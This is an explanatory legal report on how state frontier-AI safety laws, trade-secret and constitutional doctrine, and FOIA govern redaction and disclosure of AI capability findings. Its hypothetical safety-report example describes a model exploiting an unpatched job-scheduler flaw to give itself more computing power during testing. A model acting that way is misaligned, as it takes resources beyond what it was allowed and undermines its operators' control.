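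Some information about unreleased models may still come out. If the developer rewrites its AI research threshold because of the March result, it has to publish the new threshold within 30 days and justify the change. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A model counts as a frontier model because of its training, so the prohibition applies even if nobody outside the developer can use the model.

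The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have required developers to publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days, regardless of launches. The law that Illinois eventually passed instead ties reporting to launches, as California's does.

It is also uncertain whether a report must mention the March result. All three laws share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers mass casualties or enormous damage only if they result from weapons assistance, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition does not include rapid AI research. A developer could argue that its research threshold therefore does not concern catastrophic risk, but this would be hard to sustain if its own framework presents the threshold as a warning sign for loss of control.

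### What it may redact

The three states' redaction rules are almost identically worded. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version it must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and it must keep the redacted text for five years. It may not redact information merely because it is embarrassing or likely to affect the share price.

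The laws differ more in who can check the redactions.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Outsiders with a right to the full text | None | None | An independent auditor |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
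| Other differences | | The state office may consider further publication duties | Risk summaries must be machine-readable |

New York's law originally went further, with two requirements that the March amendment removed. The version signed in December 2025 required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol while the model was deployed and for five years afterward, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. It also required the developer to make unredacted versions available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

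### A worked example under the California rule

Suppose the developer's safety team drafts this paragraph for the June report:

> The model completed the AI research task in nine of ten runs. For these runs, we divided the work among 40 copies of the model and had another copy check every change against a list of 212 common errors. One copy working alone completed the task in two of ten runs. We conclude that the model meets the AI research threshold in our framework. In two runs, the model used an unpatched flaw in our job scheduler to give itself more computing power. We expect our next model to complete the task in a day.

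After the lawyers have finished, the published version reads:

> We ran the AI research task ten times, and the model completed it nine times. For these runs we used (trade secret removed). A single copy working alone completed the task twice in ten runs. We conclude that the model meets the AI research threshold in our framework. In two runs, the model used (security detail removed) to give itself more computing power.
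>
> *We removed a description of how we organized the test runs, because competitors could use it to improve the performance of their own models. We also removed the location of a security flaw that we are still repairing.*

The score stays in the report because SB 53 requires assessment results, and because it loses most of its value as a secret at launch. The arrangement of the 40 copies is a method the developer uses only internally, and a rival could adopt it in an afternoon.

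Whether to redact the single-copy result is harder to decide. Rivals would learn from it that good organization can raise the success rate from 20% to 90%, which would encourage them to look for a similar method. But they would not learn the method itself, and readers need the result to understand how much the model's abilities depend on who is using it. A redaction has to be necessary, so the developer should remove the description of the method and leave the number.

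The developer also removes only the location of the security flaw. Without the rest of that sentence, readers would assume the tests had gone smoothly, and the paragraph might become a misleading statement about the developer's management of catastrophic risk. Once engineers have repaired the flaw, security no longer justifies the redaction, but nothing in SB 53 requires the developer to restore the words.

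The developer has deleted the forecast without explanation. Because the forecast concerns the next model and the report has to cover only the one being launched, the developer can reasonably treat the deletion as editing. SB 53 does not define the difference between editing and redaction. The law also requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer could avoid redaction by writing "the model performed strongly on AI research tasks and meets our threshold". Readers would learn less from that sentence than from the redacted paragraph, but the developer would have no redaction to explain.

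Readers of the published version cannot tell whether the redacted passage describes a valuable technique or reveals, for example, that the testers gave the model half the answers.

### Hattingh's two repairs

Hattingh's main objection in September 2025 to bills then pending in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York was that a developer could redact whatever it considered a trade secret, and the bills contained no process for verifying or contesting its claims. Some claims would be doubtful, and even some valid ones would leave the public uninformed. He gives the example of a new and highly efficient safety test that a competitor could copy after hearing its basic premise. The developer might lawfully redact the entire procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good.

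Hattingh first proposes a public-interest override, under which a developer could not rely on trade secrecy to withhold information necessary "to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact for other reasons, such as national security, and legislators could name items that always stay secret, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Second, Hattingh would have the developer send its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing from the company and considering other ways to convey the information.

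There are precedents for limiting trade secret claims and for reviewing them. According to Hattingh, California denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and under federal law, companies that withhold the identity of hazardous chemicals may have to justify it to the government. Members of the public can petition for such a review.

The override would probably not change the worked example. Readers need to know that the testers tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, and the two success rates show this without revealing the method. But if the developer had tested only a single copy and reported that the model usually failed, the public could not interpret that result without knowing how little help the model had received. The override might then force the developer to describe its test setup.

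Developers have made their case against forced disclosure mainly in litigation. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has sued over AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. AB 2013 has no redaction rule for trade secrets, so the suit suggests how a developer might answer Hattingh's override. The company told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protections and said that developers spend heavily to find good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In a later brief it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, as Popular AI (2026), a newsletter, recounts in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

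That last point is serious because an official who orders publication by mistake cannot make the information secret again, whereas a mistaken redaction can be corrected later. Developers might also respond to an override by writing less down or running fewer tests. Hattingh replies that developers would still decide how to frame a report and make the first judgment about what to redact. This answers the complaint about burden better than the complaint about irreversible error. To guard against such an error, a developer would want a court to review the official's decision before publication.

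### What the enacted laws changed

None of the three enacted laws contains the override. A valid trade secret defeats disclosure however much the public needs the information.

No state adopted the contest procedure either, and New York and Illinois now give officials less access than the drafts Hattingh criticized. Every bill except California's let the attorney general request the unredacted safety protocol. New York removed that right by amendment, and Illinois gives the full text to an auditor instead. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

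Illinois comes closest to the second repair. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and show it the unredacted versions of everything published under the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the act that includes the redaction rule, so an auditor who finds that half the redactions were unnecessary should report that too.

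But the developer may also redact the auditor's report, and the state receives only the redacted copy. Illinois legislators also exempted any unredacted copy that officials hold from public-records requests, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain one somehow. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle trade secret disputes, and his doubt applies equally to the final law.

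The attorney general could also challenge a redaction by seeking a civil penalty. Each state penalizes large developers that fail to publish a compliant document, and a report with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The attorney general could probably subpoena the full text during an investigation, which gives the five-year retention rule some purpose. But the attorney general would first need grounds for suspicion, and a reader who sees only a gap and one sentence of justification will seldom have any. The maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would also do little to deter a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion from protecting a secret worth more than the penalty.

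New York's new office may consider further reporting and publication requirements through regulation. It might use this power to create a review procedure, but it would struggle to override a statutory right to redact.

### When forced publication is a taking

If a state adopted the override, a developer could claim that publication took its property. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and that publishing one can be a taking because its value depends on others not having it.

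Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to register its pesticides, and the outcome depended on when it had submitted the data. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect it. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After that, Congress let the EPA disclose health and safety data. A company that submitted data under the new rules knew the terms and received permission to sell its product in exchange, so it had no claim.

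The Court left the disclosure provisions in force and held that Monsanto could seek compensation for any taking of the data from the middle period. Hattingh incorrectly describes the Court as having struck down part of the law. A developer that won a takings claim would normally receive compensation rather than stop the disclosure. The Supreme Court repeated in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts should not block a taking where the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation.

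The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, read *Monsanto* broadly in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists where publication could reduce risks to public health. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but the court struck down the law, finding that the companies could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients to themselves. The decision does not bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, but a developer there would cite it.

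Suppose California adds Hattingh's override in 2028. For tests completed after that, a developer would be like a company that submitted pesticide data after 1978, because it would know the rules before it invested in the work. If the state instead demanded text that the developer had redacted in June 2026, the developer could argue that SB 53 allowed it to keep that text secret when it ran the tests. Hattingh wants the override early because he worries that every year of unqualified protection strengthens the expectation that it will continue.

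He may be overestimating how quickly such an expectation forms. The EPA held Monsanto's data under an express guarantee, while SB 53 permits redaction without guaranteeing that it always will. Companies in regulated industries know that legislators change reporting rules. On the other hand, the developer has never given the redacted text to anyone, and under *Philip Morris* a long tradition could substitute for an express guarantee. Frontier AI has no long tradition of regulation in either direction, so both sides would have to argue from other industries.

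States could also argue that disclosure is a condition of receiving a government benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Monsanto*, where the benefit was permission to sell a dangerous product. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Court refused to treat the ability to sell ordinary produce as a special government benefit. A state would have a stronger argument if it offered developers a license or protection from some lawsuits in return for disclosure than if it only let them do business.

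Even a developer that wins may not receive much, because compensation depends on what the owner has lost, and keeping a score secret is worth little by launch day. The loss would be larger if a law forced publication before launch, and largest if it forced disclosure of the method.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

The first major test of these arguments in AI is xAI's suit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013. Developers have had to comply with the law since January 1, 2026. According to Popular AI, the law lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

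xAI sued in late 2025 under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. It argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. To get one, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win.

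On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But xAI's takings claim depended on its datasets and related information being trade secrets under California or federal law, and the company had not shown that they were. The judge wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find that the company was likely to succeed, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

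Information about training data can still be a trade secret. A company can file the details under seal, so that the judge can read them but the public cannot, and a developer defending its test method should do so. The law's vagueness also worked against xAI. California argues that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI's disclosure under the law names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. A company that has complied in such general terms will struggle to show that compliance destroys its secrets.

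The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. The judge treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied the Supreme Court's intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires a restriction to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. In the passages reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail but not a likelihood. He wrote that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, though the evidence might show that California had better reasons. He also found that the law was probably not too vague.

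xAI appealed, and the trial judge paused the case in the meantime. Among those supporting California was the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University. In Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still have to comply with AB 2013. A ruling for xAI would block enforcement only temporarily, since the trial court has yet to decide whether the law is constitutional.

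### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply their most lenient test to simple commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose the possible costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.

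Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel noncommercial speech, which means the state must show that its requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied it to a California law that required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. The line between disinformation and legitimate argument is politically contested, and the reports would have revealed each company's opinion on where it lies. The court held that the reporting provisions were probably unconstitutional, and in February 2025 California agreed not to enforce them.

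A second Ninth Circuit decision that year may be a greater threat to safety reports. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content and to write reports on the risk. The court held that this requirement probably compelled opinions and failed strict scrutiny. A developer could describe SB 53 similarly, as a law that requires it to investigate a risk the state has defined, form a view and publish a summary. A developer whose executives consider catastrophic AI risk a fantasy would have an especially strong objection.

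SB 53 has features that should help California distinguish these cases. The developer chooses its own thresholds and summarizes assessments made under its own framework. It does not have to take sides on what people should be allowed to say online. The report accompanies a product on sale, which makes it look more like commercial speech. It also covers risks such as help with a chemical weapon, where the state has a much stronger interest than satisfying consumer curiosity. The framework's discussion of internal use is less closely tied to a sale, so it may be more vulnerable.

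In the worked example, "the model completed the task nine times in ten" is a factual statement about a product, and a court would probably allow California to require it under *Zauderer*. "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk" is a prediction on which experts disagree. "The model meets our threshold" falls between the two. It is close to a fact if the developer wrote the threshold and the test result is clear, and more like an opinion if the state wrote the threshold or the developer's staff disagree about the result.

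Litigation over California's climate laws offers a rough comparison. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on their climate-related financial risks. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California refused to block either law in an *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the financial-risk law pending appeal, but not the emissions law. That fits the distinction between measurements and opinions, although the Ninth Circuit judges gave no reasons and their order did not decide the appeal.

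The two constitutional challenges therefore apply most strongly to different parts of a safety report. Under the First Amendment, a state can most easily defend a demand for scores and test methods, because these are facts, but the methods are also what a developer can most plausibly claim as property. A general conclusion about catastrophic risk reveals almost nothing that a competitor could use, so a takings claim over it would be weak, but it is the part most open to a compelled-speech challenge. A requirement to disclose that a model has met the developer's own threshold is reasonably defensible against both challenges, because the statement is nearly factual and reveals little.

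## Requests under the US Freedom of Information Act

The safety reports that state laws require become public when a developer posts them. Information that a developer gives federal officials in confidence can also become public, through a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Before sharing a capability finding, a developer should find out which office will hold it and what that office has promised.

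### Which federal bodies hold capability findings

FOIA covers only agency records. Under the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts*, these are documents that an agency created or obtained and that it controlled when the request arrived. An agency's right to see a document does not make it an agency record. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a diabetes study that the government had funded. Officials could have demanded the data but never had, and the Court held that FOIA did not cover it. By the same reasoning, a test report that stays with the developer or its auditor is not normally an agency record, though it can become one if an official takes a copy.

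The federal body most likely to hold records on unreleased AI capabilities is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, so several agencies may hold copies of the same finding. The agreements are unpublished, and NIST did not describe their confidentiality terms in the announcement.

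Within a week, the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the department in August to ask about the removal and about reports that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its assessments. The underlying documents remain subject to FOIA after a web page is taken down, and any assessment that CAISI finished but never published is an obvious one to request.

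National security agencies may hold findings under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access to them. This access is subject to "appropriate confidentiality" and nondisclosure requirements, according to the text of the order in the Federal Register. The review can last 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the detailed terms are in a separate framework, which the White House finished by August 1 and did not plan to publish.

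The SEC may hold findings in draft filings, letters answering its staff's questions and investigation files. Its rules on confidential treatment mostly cover how a company requests confidentiality, and the agency must still justify withholding records under FOIA.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 probably gives federal agencies few new records. Six companies agreed to hire outside auditors, who report to a committee of each company's board, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord apparently requires no report to the government and sets no confidentiality terms for such a report. A federal task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has since agreed on deadlines with the companies, including December 31 for hiring the auditors (Stan (2026), in *White House says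 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

If the task force collected audit reports, a requester might first have to prove that the task force is an agency, because FOIA does not cover bodies that only advise and assist the president. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a presidential task force on deregulation was not an agency, although its members included cabinet secretaries. Copies in Clayton's office would be easier to request, because that office is an agency.

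FOIA complicates proposals for reporting to government. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers give details of current and upcoming training runs only to government bodies, because the details are commercially sensitive. The possible recipients include NIST, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the National Security Council. Anyone can send a FOIA request to NIST or the bureau, but courts have held that the National Security Council is not an agency subject to FOIA. The paper calls for recipients with strong information security, but a secure office may still have to release a document in response to a request.

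### From the request to the agency's decision

Suppose that in April the developer gives CAISI access to the unreleased model, along with the prompts and software tools that its own testers used. CAISI's staff write a 20-page report. On Monday, May 4, a journalist asks NIST for all reports since January on tests of the developer's unreleased models.

NIST has 20 working days, until June 2, to decide what it will release, and may add ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often miss these deadlines. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the national backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year and that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to process simple requests. The journalist can ask for faster processing by showing an urgent need to inform the public about government activity.

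The agency has to make a reasonable search of the places where the report is likely to be. It does not have to find every copy or create a new document. If even the model's existence is secret, NIST might refuse to confirm or deny that it has a report, although it would need an exemption that covers the fact of testing itself.

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires NIST's staff to notify the developer once they find the report and think they may have to release some of it. Agencies don't have to give notice if they have already decided to withhold the information. Each agency sets its own deadline for objections, which can be short. A developer should therefore mark confidential passages when it submits them and have a draft objection ready.

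The developer should go through the report passage by passage and state who has had access, what steps keep the passage private, what CAISI promised, and how a named type of competitor could use it. Simply saying that the report is confidential would be a weak objection. An engineer who knows the work should sign the statement. If NIST disagrees, it must explain why in writing and notify the developer before it releases anything.

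If NIST sides with the developer, it denies the request, and the journalist has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency. The journalist can sue after losing the appeal or if NIST misses its deadline.

### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets. It also protects commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that an agency obtained from a person, a term that includes companies.

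"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in the law generally. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a consumer group wanted the results of clinical studies of artificial lenses for people with cataracts. The D.C. appeals court defined a trade secret as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make or process goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The information must relate directly to production. Studies of whether the finished lenses were safe did not qualify, though the court accepted that they were commercial information.

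A test score is much like those lens studies, because it describes how well a finished model works rather than how the developer made it. The training method fits the court's definition easily. The prompts and tools are less certain to fit, unless the developer also uses them to build models.

Most capability findings therefore have to qualify as confidential commercial information. "Commercial" has its ordinary meaning, which covers a product's performance. But in a 2023 case about the companies that supplied an execution drug to the federal government, the D.C. appeals court held that information is not commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. A finding about a dangerous ability may therefore not count as commercial if the developer's only objection is that the news would alarm its customers.

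The Supreme Court interpreted the word "confidential" in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much money each store in the country received from customers using food stamps. For decades, courts had generally required proof that release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm in order to treat information as confidential. The lower courts found no such proof and ordered the government to release the figures. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

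The developer can meet the requirement about its own conduct as long as only the sixty employees and a few evaluators under contract know the score, but not after it publishes the score in its June safety report. NIST might not decide until after the launch, so the journalist may get the score from the developer's website first. If the model remains internal, the score could stay confidential for years.

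The Court did not decide whether information can be confidential without an assurance from the government, because the stores had received one. Under Justice Department guidance from 2019, an implied assurance is enough, and so is a company's own practice of secrecy if the government gave no sign of whether it would disclose the information. Courts do not have to follow this guidance. The question matters little for a developer with a written promise of confidentiality, but a developer takes a risk if it emails a memo to an official who has promised nothing, or sends information to an agency that has said it may publish what it receives.

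In 2016, Congress also barred agencies from withholding information unless they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest that an exemption protects, or another law prohibits release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the journalist Charles Seife sought records about the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The federal appeals court in New York held that the requirement applies to Exemption 4, and that the relevant interest is the company's commercial or financial interest in keeping the information private. The agency won because the drug's maker had explained how competitors could use the withheld details to develop their own drugs.

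*Seife* restores part of the harm requirement that *Argus Leader* removed. The government no longer has to prove substantial competitive harm, but it has to explain how release would damage the developer's business. This is easy for the prompts and tools, which a rival could use immediately, but much harder for an old score from a model that three better ones have since replaced.

### What government testers write

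Exemption 4 applies only to information obtained from a person, and a federal agency is not a person for this purpose. If CAISI itself runs the task ten times and the model succeeds in seven, the score is the government's own work. The developer will reply that the score describes a model it supplied in confidence.

A 2010 case about the Federal Reserve suggests that this reply is weak. Bloomberg had asked which banks borrowed from the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis. The banks had supplied information in their applications, but the New York appeals court held that the existence and terms of the loans came from the central bank's own decisions. CAISI's choice of test and its observations similarly appear to be its own. The comparison is imperfect because a score reveals a property of the developer's product, whereas a loan is the lender's own act.

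A passage does not lose protection just because a government employee wrote it. If CAISI's report describes the developer's checking software, the information in that description still comes from the developer. CAISI could avoid trouble later by putting company-supplied material in a separate appendix.

The form of the testing agreement may matter more than any of these cases. If a federal laboratory and a company sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), federal law lets the laboratory's director withhold results for up to five years if they would have been confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. This protection covers the government's own findings, which Exemption 4 normally does not. CAISI has a CRADA with the nonprofit OpenMined, according to NIST. CAISI did not say in its May announcement whether its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft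 and xAI are also CRADAs, so an outsider can't tell whether a CAISI score is readily available or could be withheld until 2031.

Exemption 5 covers communications within and between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. It protects legal advice and internal deliberations, so that officials can argue frankly before they decide. A CAISI employee's recommendation that another agency test the model further would normally qualify, but a statement of how many runs succeeded normally would not, because it is a fact. Agencies also have to show how releasing a particular deliberation would do harm, and a general fear that staff will become less candid is not enough.

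Drafts receive strong protection. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let agencies withhold draft opinions on whether a proposed rule would harm endangered species. The drafts turned out to be the agencies' last word on that version of the rule, but the agencies had not treated them as final. If CAISI's managers never sign off on an unwelcome test report, the government can argue that it is still a draft. The journalist would answer that other officials relied on it as CAISI's settled view.

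Exemption 5 seldom covers a developer's own letters to the agency. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat communications from outsiders pursuing their own interests as part of the government's internal discussions.

### Classified information and laws that bar release

Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The government can classify a company's information if it controls that information and disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Judges usually defer to a detailed explanation from the agency. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, so findings about hacking will often be unavailable to requesters. The president's order on classification forbids classifying information to prevent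 embarrassment or restrain competition, but requesters rarely have the evidence to prove either motive.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy or gives specific criteria for withholding. A statute passed after October 2009 must also refer expressly to this exemption. Several such statutes could cover capability findings, but each has limits that a developer could overlook.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government investigate industry and demand records. Under section 705(d), information obtained this way stays secret if the company requests confidentiality or the president deems the information confidential, unless the president decides that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense. President Biden's order on AI, since rescinded, relied on the act, and a future president could do so again. But section 705(d) does not protect a memo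 that a developer volunteers to CAISI. Congress renews this part of the act for limited periods, so a developer would need to check that it is in force.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security about the security of essential systems, such as power grids. The company must request this protection with a specified statement. A finding that an AI model can break into a power company's control system might qualify if the developer sends it to the department, but a copy sent only to NIST would not.

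The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures that companies share with the federal government under the act. An unrepaired software flaw that the model discovered is an indicator. The model's overall success rate at finding flaws probably isn't, since nobody could use the number to recognize or stop an attack. According to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and Congress was considering an extension to December 11. Anyone relying on the act has to check whether it is still in force, but information shared while it was in force remains protected.

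Whether two other laws apply depends on which agency holds the document. A 1959 statute lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities. The Export Control Reform Act protects license applications and related information at the Commerce Department from disclosure. The department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to two models.

### Releasing the rest of the document

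If an exemption covers only part of a report, FOIA requires the agency to release any other part that it can reasonably separate, and to mark what it has deleted and why. The agency may withhold a page entirely if the remaining words would be meaningless.

In the example, NIST might treat the report as follows, assuming that it has no CRADA and has classified nothing.

| Passage | Source | Likely decision |
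|---|---|---|
| Prompts and software tools | Developer | Withhold under Exemption 4 |
| Score of nine in ten | Developer | Withhold until the developer publishes it |
| Score of seven in ten | CAISI | Probably release |
| Unrepaired flaws in other companies' software | Developer, sharing under the 2015 act | Withhold under Exemption 3 |
| Recommendation for further tests | CAISI | Withhold under Exemption 5 |
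| Statement that the model met the developer's threshold | CAISI | Probably release |

CAISI may have got a score of seven where the developer got nine because CAISI used simpler tools. Releasing only the lower score would mislead readers and might unsettle investors who have read a more confident statement in the developer's filings. FOIA does not let an agency withhold a score because it needs context, but NIST can add an explanation when it releases the document.

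### The journalist's lawsuit and the developer's

The journalist can sue in Washington, D.C., whatever state they live in. The judge considers the matter afresh and the agency has to justify withholding the records, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado summarized in a different FOIA case. That court also reads exemptions narrowly, which is in some tension with *Argus Leader*, in which the Supreme Court refused to add limits that are not in Exemption 4's text.

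NIST would normally file sworn statements supporting its redactions and a Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case, which lists the withheld passages and the reason for each. The journalist has to argue against the redactions without seeing what is under them. The judge can read the full report privately but often relies on the sworn statements. Most cases end without a trial. Here the judge would probably order NIST to release CAISI's score and its statement about the threshold, and let it withhold the tools, the software flaws and the recommendation.

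The developer should ask to join the case, because it knows more than NIST about the harm from disclosure and the government may give up first. In *Argus Leader*, the Agriculture Department chose not to appeal after losing at trial, and a grocery trade association took the case to the Supreme Court.

If NIST instead decides to release the tools, the developer has to sue before the release date. The Supreme Court set the rules for such suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). As a defense contractor, Chrysler had to give the government reports on its hiring of women and minorities, and it sued to stop an agency from releasing them. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but do not require them to, so Chrysler could not base its claim on FOIA itself.

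Chrysler could rely indirectly on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act. It punishes federal employees who disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Violators lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Companies cannot sue under the statute, but the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts block unlawful agency actions, including releases that violate the Trade Secrets Act.

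The D.C. appeals court later held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 does. So if the developer's tools fall under Exemption 4, NIST can't choose to release them unless another law authorizes it. The developer would have a weaker case for withholding CAISI's own score, because the agency did not obtain that score from the developer.

Agencies can also argue that the Trade Secrets Act exempts them from the foreseeable-harm requirement, which does not apply where a law prohibits disclosure. This argument is circular, because the Act prohibits only disclosures that no law authorizes, and FOIA authorizes any disclosure it requires. An agency relying on the Act must therefore assume that FOIA does not require release, which is what it is trying to prove.

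NIST has to justify withholding the records in the journalist's lawsuit, but in the developer's lawsuit, the developer has to show that NIST's decision was unlawful or unreasonable. The judge in the developer's case usually looks only at the information NIST had when it made the decision, so the objection letter may be the developer's only real chance to explain why the tools are valuable.

### The request for the White House's review framework

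Nobody appears to have used FOIA to obtain a federal report on an unreleased AI model's abilities. The closest known request concerns the rules under which the government examines such models. On August 7, 2026, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework created under Executive Order 14409 and for records showing which companies take part and the legal authority for it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws (Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026)).

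The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The White House science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment. El-Mallawany, a lawyer at Protect Democracy, told the court that the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau had not acknowledged the requests by September 1. Her organization sued that day and asked the judge to order faster processing.

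In September the organization agreed to narrow its request. On October 30 the government told it that all 30 records, totaling 60 pages, were exempt and that no part of them could be released separately, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The lawsuit may have sped up the response, since twelve weeks is quick by recent standards, but the organization had received none of the documents. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons as of early November.

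The government's case looks strongest for a draft executive order from May, which it withheld under Exemption 5. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and a central purpose of that exemption is to protect legal advice given before a decision.

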